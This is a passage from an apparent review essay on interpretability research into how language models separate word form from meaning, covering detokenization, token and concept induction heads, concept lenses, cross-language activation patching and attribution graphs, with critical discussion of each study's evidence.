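In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest of the nine models, $W$ was 0.117 and $M$ was 0.076, a difference of 0.041. The ratio of this difference to the full range $B-N$ was 0.45, which implies a range of about 0.091. If word and meaning contribute independently, their contributions differ by 0.041 and add up to 0.091. The word then contributes about 0.066, more than two and a half times the meaning's 0.025. This split is rough, because Ait Hou and Hwa say only that the interaction between word and meaning was below 0.04 in every model, and 0.04 would be a large part of the range.

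The ratio was above zero at every layer of every model, the smallest of which had 110 million parameters, but it fell with depth. It went from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last in GPT-2, and from 0.911 to 0.261 in LLaMA-2-13B. The ratio did not always fall steadily. In ELECTRA, a model that reads text in both directions, it fell to 0.250 in the middle layers and then rose to 0.542.

The design probably favours the word somewhat. Ait Hou and Hwa measured each state at the point where the model had just processed the word, and most of their models process text only from left to right. If "bank" comes early in a sentence, its state in such a model cannot reflect a later "river" or "loan" that would show which sense is meant. Synonyms are also rarely exact, and only 251 of the 407 words had one in the collection. Still, the result held for models that use the whole sentence at every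 position, and on newer text from Wikipedia.

Much of the word's effect came from a small part of the space. For 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activity for a synonym from the average for the word, then found the main directions in which these differences varied. Removing 20 of GPT-2's 3,072 dimensions cut the gap between $W$ and $M$ from 0.119 to 0.047, and the ratio from 0.65 to 0.41. Removing 50 reversed the gap. However, these results can't all be right, because the paper also reports that $W$ rose and $M$ fell, which would have widened the gap.

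Information about meaning was present too, but concentrated in fewer neurons. Under 1% of neurons in GPT-2 responded very differently to the two senses of a word. A probe on these neurons identified the sense 91.1% of the time, against 68.9% for random neurons and 41.9% for neurons that responded alike to both senses. Ait Hou and Hwa had chosen the neurons for this difference, so the comparison exaggerates their advantage. In another test, on 20 words, a classifier using the neurons that responded alike still reached 83.6% accuracy, against 89.8% for the most selective quarter, so the sense of a word must be spread more widely than the first result suggests.

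A developer who wants to remove one "Harry" and keep the other would need to find neurons that distinguish the two. Ait Hou and Hwa tried something close to this in GPT-2 by fixing the activity of selected neurons at its average. For one set of senses, this raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with the targeted sense and by only 0.10 on sentences with the other sense. For the opposite set, perplexity on sentences with the targeted sense rose by 0.55, which is not convincing because switching off random neurons changed perplexity by as much as 0.64.

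Sparse autoencoders do not fully separate the senses of a word. These networks rewrite a model's internal states as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, ideally with one meaning per feature. Between 18% and 36% of the features active for these words responded about equally to both senses, and a dictionary four times larger made little difference. Ait Hou and Hwa attribute this to word form, but that cannot be the whole explanation. One of their example features responds to 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", so it cannot be encoding the form of any one of them.

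### Paraphrases against near-copies

Sentences allow a harder test, because changing one word can reverse the meaning and leave nearly everything else intact. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used sets of three sentences such as these:

- Anchor: "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes"
- Paraphrase: "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes."
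- Distractor: "People standing near a table with closed pizza boxes."

A layer succeeds on a triplet if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. With $\delta_\ell$ as the distance between two states at layer $\ell$, and $D$ as the set of triplets $(a,p,d)$, the success rate is

$$\mathrm{SR}_\ell=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(a,p,d)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[\delta_\ell(a,p)<\min\{\delta_\ell(a,d),\,\delta_\ell(p,d)\}\big].$$

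The bracket equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the three distances were in random order, a third of the triplets would succeed.

Rizwan and colleagues ran the test on versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and on two embedding models, which developers train to place texts with similar meanings close together. Shared wording caused errors at every layer, though fewer in later layers, especially in models further trained to follow instructions. The embedding models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or place, but did badly when only an attribute or a relation changed, as in the pizza box example.

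These errors have practical effects. In 64% of cases, BERTScore, a metric that uses internal states to judge summaries, gave a text that was full of the right words but was not a summary a score at least as high as the real summary's. Shared wording also causes edits to a model's facts to affect unrelated prompts.

Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the input token from its hidden state at different layers. The token was easy to identify in the first layers, hardest around the middle, somewhat easier later on, and harder again near the output. Performance on many standard tests of meaning also stalled or dipped at 40–60% of the model's depth, where shared wording distorted the comparison most. In these layers, it is hard to recover the exact token with a linear probe, yet texts with similar wording still have similar states.

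This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues, who found the clearest signs of shared meaning in the middle layers. Most of the conflict comes from the studies' different baselines. A sentence about Harry Potter can be much closer to its translation than to a random sentence, but even closer to a copy of itself with one crucial word changed. The models differ too. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) found that paraphrases had dissimilar states in the early layers of the very large DeepSeek-V3 and the most similar states in its central layers. In Gemma 3 12B, which Rizwan and colleagues also tested, the similarity peaked earlier and then dipped.

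### Familiar words in unfamiliar tokens

Researchers can also change a text's tokens without changing its letters. A tokenizer always divides the same text in the same way, so a model that normally receives " Harry" as one token will not have learned from " H" followed by "arry". But both pieces can be in its vocabulary, and researchers can feed them to the model directly. If the model's knowledge of Harry Potter depended on one exact sequence of tokens, the model should fail to use that knowledge when the name is split this way.

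Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three models trained to follow instructions on 20 benchmarks, splitting the text either at random into smaller tokens or into single characters. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. The other two models kept less. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the experiment in 27 languages on six tasks, and most of the losses were larger.

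| Study | Model | Kept with random splits | Kept with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, English | Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, English | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, English | OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2% | 59.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Qwen3-8B | 88.6% | 83.9% |
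| Ghosh and Jyothi, 27 languages | Gemma-3-12B | 90.1% | 79.1% |

The two studies used different tasks, so the rows for Llama-3.1-8B are only roughly comparable. Ghosh and Jyothi found larger losses in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Most of the loss remained when they chose unusual splits with about as many tokens as the normal ones, so longer inputs were not the main cause.

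A model can recognise a word and still be affected by how it is split into tokens. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat oddly split words, and it succeeded about nine times in ten, both before and after instruction training. But when they asked it to pick out the misspelled word from a pair in which the other was only oddly split, it did little better than guessing. Before instruction training, models like this one also responded to oddly split text as if it were misspelled, adding misspellings of their own. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". The reply was on topic, so the model had understood at least part of the request, but it was still imitating an oddity that existed only in the tokens.

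Sometimes splitting text in an unfamiliar way even helps the model. Llama-3.1-8B normally receives long numbers in groups of three digits counted from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do when they write commas in large numbers, the model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Unusual tokens also disturb the shared space between languages. Ghosh and Jyothi used the last token's final state to search for each sentence's translation, and the search became less accurate when the sentences were split into unusual tokens. *TokDrift* (2025) reports a related effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reading computer code. Some spacing changes that altered the tokens but not what the program does made the states less similar, even in the middle layers.

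### How meaning can be usable when form dominates

These results are compatible if meaning is a small but separate part of the state. Suppose a state is the sum of a form part of length 3 and a meaning part of length 1, and that different parts are all at right angles. The cosine similarity is then 9/10 for two states with the same word and different meanings, but only 1/10 for two states with the same meaning and different words. A later layer that reads only the direction of the meaning part still recovers the meaning without error. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) argues more generally that cosine similarity is a shallow measure and can miss features that sentences share.

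Acevedo and colleagues show that real states do separate in this way to some extent. For each of about 2,000 English sentences $X$, they averaged the states of its translations into six languages. The average $T$ should keep what the translations have in common and blur what is particular to each language. They then removed the part of the English state that lay along it:

$$X' = X-\frac{X\cdot T}{\|T\|^2}\,T.$$

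Before the removal, the correct English paraphrase was among the three nearest candidates 85% of the time. Afterwards, this fell to 66%, while a classifier still identified the sentence's grammatical pattern with 85% accuracy, as before. Removing an average over sentences with the same grammar instead reduced the classifier's accuracy from 85% to 10% and slightly improved the paraphrase search, to 90%.

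Since $T$ contained no English, its effect on English paraphrases is good evidence of something shared across languages. But the search still succeeded two times in three, so $T$ was far from all of the meaning. Even in the central layers, the averages for meaning and grammar together made up at most about 40% of the squared length of a state. Acevedo and colleagues did not test how the removal changes what the model writes.

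Some aspects of meaning may not be available in a single vector. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, used sentence pairs in which paraphrases and non-paraphrases had equal word overlap. For example, "Harry taught Ron chess" and "Ron taught Harry chess" would be a non-paraphrase pair. When models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families read the two sentences separately, the cosine of their final-token states separated paraphrases from non-paraphrases with an AUC of only about 0.52–0.61. When the models read both sentences in one prompt, a linear probe on the last token reached 0.90–0.96. The probe's AUC fell to chance when Deng replaced the second sentence with an unrelated one.

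Deng concludes that a model only computes whether two sentences mean the same thing when it reads them together. The states from reading them separately do contain the necessary information, because a small network that could compare every token of both sentences reached 0.68–0.87. But it needed 49,000 training pairs, about forty times as many as the linear probe. Predicting the next token also doesn't particularly require an ordinary language model to summarise a whole sentence at its last token.

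For some models, probes on the internal state detected whether two sentences meant the same thing better than the model's own answers did. When Deng asked the models directly, Qwen2.5-7B's answers had an AUC of 0.94, equal to that of the probe on its internal state. Answers from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B scored only about 0.61, although probes on their states reached 0.90 and 0.92. Judged by its answers alone, Llama 3 would have seemed barely able to tell the sentences apart.

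## Joining tokens into words, and the two ways a model copies them

When Zheng and colleagues split familiar words into unfamiliar pieces, the models kept most of their performance, so they must join the pieces somewhere. Models also have to do this with ordinary text. For example, the Llama-2-7b tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which relates to north or east. This joining, which researchers call detokenization, produces a lexical item but not yet a concept.

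### What happens at the last token of a name

In a model that reads from left to right, the whole name "Harry Potter" is first available at "Potter", so researchers look there for the joined unit.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, tested whether the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" still encodes "Star". They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token and nearby tokens from the hidden state, with a separate probe for each layer and position. At the last token of a multi-token name, the probes' accuracy on both the current and earlier tokens fell sharply within the first layers. The same drop appeared at the last token of ordinary multi-token words, but not at most other tokens. At single-token names, the probes still recovered the preceding token almost perfectly, so the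 drop seems to come from joining tokens and not from being a name.

A shortage of names in the probes' training data probably doesn't explain the result. The probes did much better on the first and middle tokens of the same names, and the token sequences in the names were about as rare in the training data as the other sequences.

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for any run of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$. Let $\delta(t,i)$ be the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at position $t$ gives to the correct token at position $t+i$. The score is

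$$\psi_{p,q}=\frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0)+\sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1}s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big),$$

where $s(t,i)$ is 1 if position $t+i$ lies inside the run and −1 if it lies outside. A run scores highly if its tokens lose track of one another but not of their neighbours.

They used the score to cut 500 Wikipedia articles into segments. For Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the recurring segments were multi-token words or names, but the method found fewer than 2% of all such words and names in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the segments were multi-token words or names. The score therefore detects them poorly, although some of the Llama-3 segments were whole expressions such as "thank you for your understanding". A stock phrase like "the boy who lived" might become a unit in the same way.

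"Erasure" may also overstate what the probes measured, because a joined name might still record its spelling in a form that a linear probe misses, as the next study suggests it often does.

### An inner lexicon

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, proposed that models have an inner lexicon, a store of words much larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. They first compared 10,000 English words with nonwords made by shuffling the words' tokens while keeping typical beginnings at the beginning and typical endings at the end. A simple classifier based on the most similar states in Llama-2-7b told words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13 when it used the state at the last token. It reached only 61% at the second-to-last token, so common sequences of tokens were not enough to explain the higher accuracy.

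A harder test was whether the model could use the joined state as a word. Kaplan and colleagues ran a word through the model, took the hidden state at its last token, and inserted that single vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. The new prompt contained none of the word's tokens. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the complete word 64% of the time, though nothing in its training had ever placed such a vector at its input. The spelling was therefore still recoverable from a position where the erasure probes had largely lost it. (The two studies used different words, so this is an inference across them.)

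For 22.6% of the words, no layer gave a state that the model could repeat. These words may be missing from the lexicon, or the prompt may have failed to elicit them. In the classification test, the real words that the classifier labeled as nonwords were often rare, such as "Unitarianism". A famous name like "Harry Potter" is therefore more likely to have a joined state than a minor character's name.

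Kaplan and colleagues also artificially split words that normally have one token, which let them compare the state at the last piece with the intact word's own token embedding. In the middle layers, the state was closest to that embedding more than 80% of the time. When a typo had split the word, the state still matched the correct spelling about 40% of the time. The joined unit is therefore somewhat independent of spelling.

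### How attention and MLP layers join the pieces

In layers 1 and 2, the second token of a two-token word attends to the first much more strongly than an ordinary word attends to the word before it. In later layers, this attention falls by up to 90%. Kaplan and colleagues found that MLP layers then add vectors resembling the whole word. When they removed only those additions, which occurred in about 5% of layers, the model's success at forming the whole word fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had little effect.

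The loss also made the model worse at recalling facts. Llama-2-7b correctly named the capitals of countries whose names are split into several tokens 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% after random removals, and to 41% after removing the additions that matched the country's name. The joined state therefore meets the criterion of use, at least for these facts.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps using pairs of split words. "Po-or" and "err-or" end in the same token, but Llama-2-7b joined the pieces of "poor" well and those of "error" badly. Moving one attention output, at the last token in layer 1, from the "po-or" run to the "err-or" run carried the final state 53% of the way to "poor", averaged over thousands of such pairs. For pairs that begin with the same token, such as "fo-lder" and "fo-od", moving the attention output had almost no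 effect, but moving the MLP output carried the final state 53% of the way to the other word. Attention therefore brings a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in twelve models.

The position of a split can determine whether a model still processes the pieces as one word. Llama-2-7b treated "ad-vanced" almost like the intact word, but after "advance-d" it predicted continuations such as "raft", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word (as in "draft").

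The two studies disagree about how literally to take the lexicon. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the MLP's output by different amounts and found that the joined state improved smoothly up to normal strength. They concluded that the MLP does not look up stored entries. But adding half of a looked-up vector would also move the state part of the way, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. Kaplan and colleagues had also described a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors and may store a word in more than one layer. Joining also has intermediate stages. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) followed the name "Layla", split into the tokens "L", "ay" and "la". "Lay" was readable at the second token in the first layer, and the full name at the last token in the fifth. They found similar merging in several languages.

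Busigin and Pinter tested only words that have their own token, because the method requires an intact word for comparison. "Harry Potter" has no single token, so the evidence for the mechanism for names comes mainly from the other studies.

### Two kinds of induction head

Once a model has joined a word's tokens, it can repeat the word in two ways. Suppose a text contains "I hear the cardinals", with "cardinals" split into "card" and "inals", and later repeats "I hear the". Elhage, Olsson and colleagues found attention heads that attend to the earlier "card" and raise its probability as the next token, then do the same for "inals". These token induction heads copy one token at a time, so they seem badly suited to translation, where a word and its equivalent can have different numbers of tokens.

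Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for heads that copy a whole word at once, which they call concept induction heads. A head that copies all of "cardinals" should make "inals" more likely even before the model has written "card".

To test this, they built prompts in two halves. The first half is a series of random tokens followed by a name. The second half repeats the random tokens and stops after the first token of the name. They then made a corrupted version with different random tokens throughout the first half, so that the model had nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the last random token before the name begins again, and put it in the same place in the corrupted prompt. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the concept copying score is the average effect on the second token of the name, $c_2$:

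$$\mathrm{Concept}(l,h)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\Big[P_{\text{patched}}(c_2)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal C$ is a set of 1,024 names. For the token copying score, they replaced the names with series of random tokens, $\mathcal R$, and measured the effect on the first token, $r_1$:

$$\mathrm{Token}(l,h)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big[P_{\text{patched}}(r_1)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(r_1)\Big].$$

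A head could get a high concept score by copying any two tokens in a row. To check for this, Feucht and colleagues also measured the effect on the second random token. The largest effects were at most a third as big as those for names. In all four models they studied, heads with high concept scores did not tend to have high token scores.

The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. Before the model copies "windowpane", token heads attend to its first token and concept heads attend to its last, where the joined unit should be. Some heads attend to both.

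Single heads have very small effects. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, about ten times the effect of the next best. Feucht and colleagues therefore had to switch off many heads together to see what the heads do.

### Removing one route at a time

They gave each model a numbered list of ten words and the start of a second list with the matching answers, and scored the tenth answer. In some tasks the answer was an English translation, a synonym or an antonym. In others the model had to capitalise the words, copy English words exactly, or copy nonsense made of random tokens. They ranked the heads by each score and switched off the top ones by replacing their outputs with averages from unrelated text. The results for Llama-2-7b were the clearest:

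| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy drops sharply | largely intact |
| Copying nonsense | largely intact | fails |
| Copying or capitalising English words | largely intact | largely intact |

Removing either group of heads damaged a task that the model could still do without the other group. If one group simply mattered more, removing it should have hurt every task more. The model could still copy English words after either removal because it can copy them by either route.

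Without their top 32 token heads, the Llama models began to paraphrase. Asked to repeat a sentence exactly, Llama-2-7b changed "in many cases" to "many times" and moved phrases around but kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a single line that did the same thing. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which a person may read "canary" aloud as "parrot". They selected these examples and chose the number of heads to bring out the effect, so the examples don't show how often a model would preserve the meaning.

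Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave broadly similar results on the word lists, though in OLMo-2-7b removing the concept heads also damaged nonsense copying. Pythia-6.9b fitted the account less well, because removing its token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two routes may still be partly fused in Pythia, which trained on 0.3 trillion tokens while the other models trained on at least 2 trillion. If so, models may separate the routes late in training.

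Word length could also have produced the pattern. The concept score selects heads that help with the second token of a name, so these heads might handle long words, not meaning. Feucht and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-2-7b with words of one, two and three tokens. When every word had one token, removing concept heads still hurt translation more than it hurt exact copying, but the gap was smaller, perhaps because token heads help with translation when there is only one token to move.

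To translate a word, the model must work out what task it is doing as well as what the word means. Function vector heads carry information about the task, and they are just as necessary for translation as concept heads. In both Llama models, the top concept head is also the top function vector head, so the ablations alone can't show that concept heads carry meaning. Moving concept heads' outputs between prompts gives better evidence, because it changes the word that the model translates but not the language it answers in.

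Later work found that models also use these heads outside word lists. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing a small set of concept-copying heads made models much less accurate at using the pronoun a text had given for a person.

These experiments show that models can handle meaning and form through separate enough routes that researchers can damage one and mostly spare the other. The evidence covers small units, mainly single words and names, in models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The heads copy from the prompt, so switching off Llama's concept heads would make it worse at translating a passage about Harry Potter but would not necessarily remove anything it had learned about him in training.

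### Arithmetic with meanings and spellings

The weights of the two kinds of head offer a way to read meaning and form separately from the same hidden state. Each attention head has a matrix $V$ that reads from a state and a matrix $O$ that writes the result back. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added the products of these matrices for the 80 top concept heads, $C_{80}$, in Llama-2-7b:

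$$L_{\text{concept}}=\sum_{(l,h)\in C_{80}}O_{(l,h)}V_{(l,h)}.$$

Multiplying a hidden state by this matrix, called the concept lens, gives roughly what the concept heads would copy from that state. A token lens uses the token heads instead.

They tested the lenses on the kind of analogies made famous by word2vec, an early method for producing word vectors. If the vectors for capitals differ from those for their countries in a consistent way, Athens − Greece + China should land near Beijing. With raw hidden states, the nearest candidate was correct 47% of the time. With the concept lens, this rose to 80%, about as accurate as the model's own answers when it was given five examples. The candidates came only from the words in the task, which made the test easier than choosing from all words.

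The token lens did better on changes of spelling. Feucht, Wallace and Bau report that it reached about 80% accuracy on analogies such as coding − code + dance = dancing, compared with about 30% for raw states. Plural nouns worked through either lens, which makes sense because a plural changes both a word's meaning and its spelling. Other relations failed, including the one between national parks and their locations. Opposites can't work in this form, because the step from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the step back.

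The concept lens can also separate different meanings of the same string. On the web page for the dual-route study, Feucht, Todd and colleagues apply it to the state at "inals" in "cardinals" and convert the result to tokens. Depending on the prompt, the top tokens relate to birds, the Catholic Church or sport. The state therefore shows contrast, although the demonstration covers only three senses of one word.

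The lens's matrix has full rank, so it discards none of the state's 4,096 dimensions outright and doesn't isolate meaning in a separate part that a developer could remove. Keeping only the matrix's 256 strongest dimensions gave about the same accuracy on the analogies, but Feucht (2026) points out in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* that it didn't improve the results. A few hundred dimensions are enough to read these meanings, though the meanings may also be present in the dimensions that the test left out.

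## Swapping concepts inside a running model

Researchers can use the concept lens to read from a model's state that "cardinals" means birds, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the internal features that most affected its grammar probes had no similar effect on the text the model wrote.

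### Patching between translation prompts

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching, which copies a state from one run of a model into another. If $S$ is the source prompt and $T$ the target prompt, they set

$$h_i^{(j)}(T) = h_{i'}^{(j)}(S),$$

so that the state at position $i$ after layer $j$ becomes the one from position $i'$ in the source run. The model then finishes the target run as usual.

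Each prompt gave Llama-2-7B five words with their translations, followed by a sixth word to translate. One correct French translation of "cloud" is "nuage", whose first token is "nu". Many words have several good translations, so Dumas and colleagues collected them from a multilingual dictionary and added up the probabilities of their first tokens.

Suppose the source prompt asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. Dumas and colleagues copied the state at the last token of the source prompt into the target run, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs of prompts. The most likely answer depended on the layer:

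| Layer of the copied state | Answer | Concept | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 | lemon | Chinese |
| 12–16 | limone | lemon | Italian |
| 17–31 | libro | book | Italian |

In the early layers, the state at the last position contains nothing specific to the translation, so replacing it makes no difference, even when the new state comes from a prompt with random words and languages. By layer 12, the state includes the output language but not yet the concept. Copying it therefore switches the answer to Italian, but the model still gets "lemon" from earlier in its own prompt. In later layers, the copied state also includes the concept.

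This swap can change the language and keep the concept, but it never produces "book" in Chinese, because information about the language reaches the last position before information about the concept. Dumas and colleagues therefore made the swap at the word being translated, replacing the state at the last token of the French word with the state at the last token of the German word from layer $j$ onwards. For any $j$ from 0 to 15, the model was very likely to answer with the Chinese word for "book". Feucht and colleagues later got a similar result by moving only the outputs of concept induction heads.

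### Averaging a concept over several languages

The swaps alone don't show that the concept is independent of language. A model might store "Buch" as a specifically German concept and have a separate way of translating German concepts into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging the states of the same word in several languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, then the average over $k$ languages is

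$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C+z_{\ell_i}\right)=z_C+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{\ell_i}.$$

If the model stores concepts separately from language, averaging across languages leaves the concept intact and blurs only the language. But if the model ties each concept to a language, the average mixes several language-specific concepts and should be harder to translate.

Dumas and colleagues averaged the model's states for words in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, which made the correct Chinese answer more likely than using the German state alone. Averaging over five German prompts with different examples didn't help, so the benefit came from combining languages rather than from smoothing out noise. They compare the average to a majority vote, in which languages where the model identifies the concept correctly make up for those where it doesn't. Averaging across languages also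 worked better than using a single language in five other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

However, one of the five input languages was Chinese, so the average included a state for the word the model had to write, which may account for part of the improvement. Another of their experiments largely avoids this problem. They put an averaged state into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition, and the model wrote a definition of the new concept. When the definitions were in English or French, none of the averaged words came from the language of the definition. These definitions were still at least as close to real dictionary definitions as those the model wrote when prompted normally.

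All the concepts were things you can draw, such as a book or a lemon. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test more complex concepts, or ones specific to a single language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. The order of the steps also depends on the task. They report that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts, although much of that process was independent of language. A question about Harry Potter's school is closer to fact recall than to translating "lemon".

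### The opposite of "small"

Copying a whole state shows that it contains "book", but not which part of the state does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied smaller units in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a network to stand in for the model's MLP layers, using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they traced how the features influenced one another and the answer, discarded the weaker influences, and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, describes the stand-in network rather than Claude, so they tested it by changing the same features in Claude.

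One set of prompts asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for oppositeness led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and selected the right word. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced each part in turn:

| Part | Features removed | Features added | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | opposite | synonym | a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
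| Operand | smallness | heat | an opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | the prompt's language | another language | the answer in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, so they meet the criteria of invariance and use for this task.

The features were not equally important in every language. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to remain in all three graphs. Some of the others may have fallen just below the cutoff. Even so, a feature can be active in two languages and matter much more in one of them, so counting only active features tends to overstate how much of the computation two languages share.

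The operation swap also required much more feature activity than normal. Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their activity on a real synonym prompt, and the answer in each language changed at about four times the real prompt's level. If these features carried everything the model used to represent the operation, their normal activity should have been enough. The model probably also represents "opposite" elsewhere, and the extra activity was needed to outweigh that representation. Pushing a model so far from its normal state can also cause behaviour that would not otherwise occur. Dumas and colleagues avoided this by copying states that the model had produced itself, but they could not tell which part of each state mattered.

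### When the prompt leaves out the name

Each of those prompts contained the word "small" or its translation. Two other experiments by Lindsey and colleagues are more like the "the boy who lived" case.

Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", although the prompt never mentions Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found active features for Texas and replaced them with features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", California's capital, so the features for the state helped determine the answer. But the researchers also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", which could survive if a developer removed the Texas features.

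The other prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache, nausea and slightly abnormal liver tests. It asked which one further symptom a doctor should check for. Claude's most likely answers were disturbed vision and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but features that respond most strongly to that word were active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which the model had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

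This is good evidence that a description can activate many of the same features as a name, and that the model uses them. However, the suppressed group also included features that respond to discussions of the disease's symptoms. Suppressing these could have made the model less likely to mention disturbed vision without changing its concept of the disease. The main experiment also used only one prompt. A stricter test would suppress only the features shared by the name and the description.

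### Measuring the overlap between languages

Individual prompts can't show how much two languages share overall. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer, let $A$ be the set of features active anywhere in a paragraph and $B$ the set active anywhere in its translation. Their measure, intersection over union, is

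$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If 60 features are active on each version and 30 of them are shared, the overlap is 30 out of 90 distinct features, or one third. The baseline is the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Translations shared few features in the first and last layers and more in the middle ones. The overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research for general readers, reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the measure counts a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one.

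Overlap also grows with the length of the text. This could be because a longer text gives more features a chance to become active for irrelevant reasons. To check this, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, compares the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences shared more features than the first, even though they were not longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences shared fewer features than the first. Both results suggest that a model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more of a text. A page about Hogwarts and its French translation may therefore share far more features than the phrase "the boy who lived" and its translation.

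### Shared grammar

Brinkmann and colleagues also found grammatical features that languages share. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of each model, and a linear probe for every combination of language and grammatical property, such as number in German. They estimated which 32 features most influenced each probe. For a given property, the overlap between languages reached 50%, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap was about as high in the mostly English model as in the multilingual one.

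Switching off the features that mattered in at least two languages reduced the Llama probes' performance to 61%, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so a small group accounted for most of the drop. These results show which features the probes relied on, but the model may not rely on the same ones when writing.

To test how features affect the model's own output, Brinkmann and colleagues changed one feature at a time while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to change a translation's tense, number or gender, usually without changing its other properties. For some properties, though, changing one feature was often not enough. The changes required feature activity well above the normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. *The Same but Different*, a case study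 of English and Chinese, also reports evidence that models use the same circuit for grammatical processes the two languages share.

These results about number and tense may not extend to a particular character and the facts about him. Almost every sentence involves number and tense, so training strongly favors learning them once and reusing them across languages. It favors this less for a minor character who appears mostly in English text.

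### Do models think in English?

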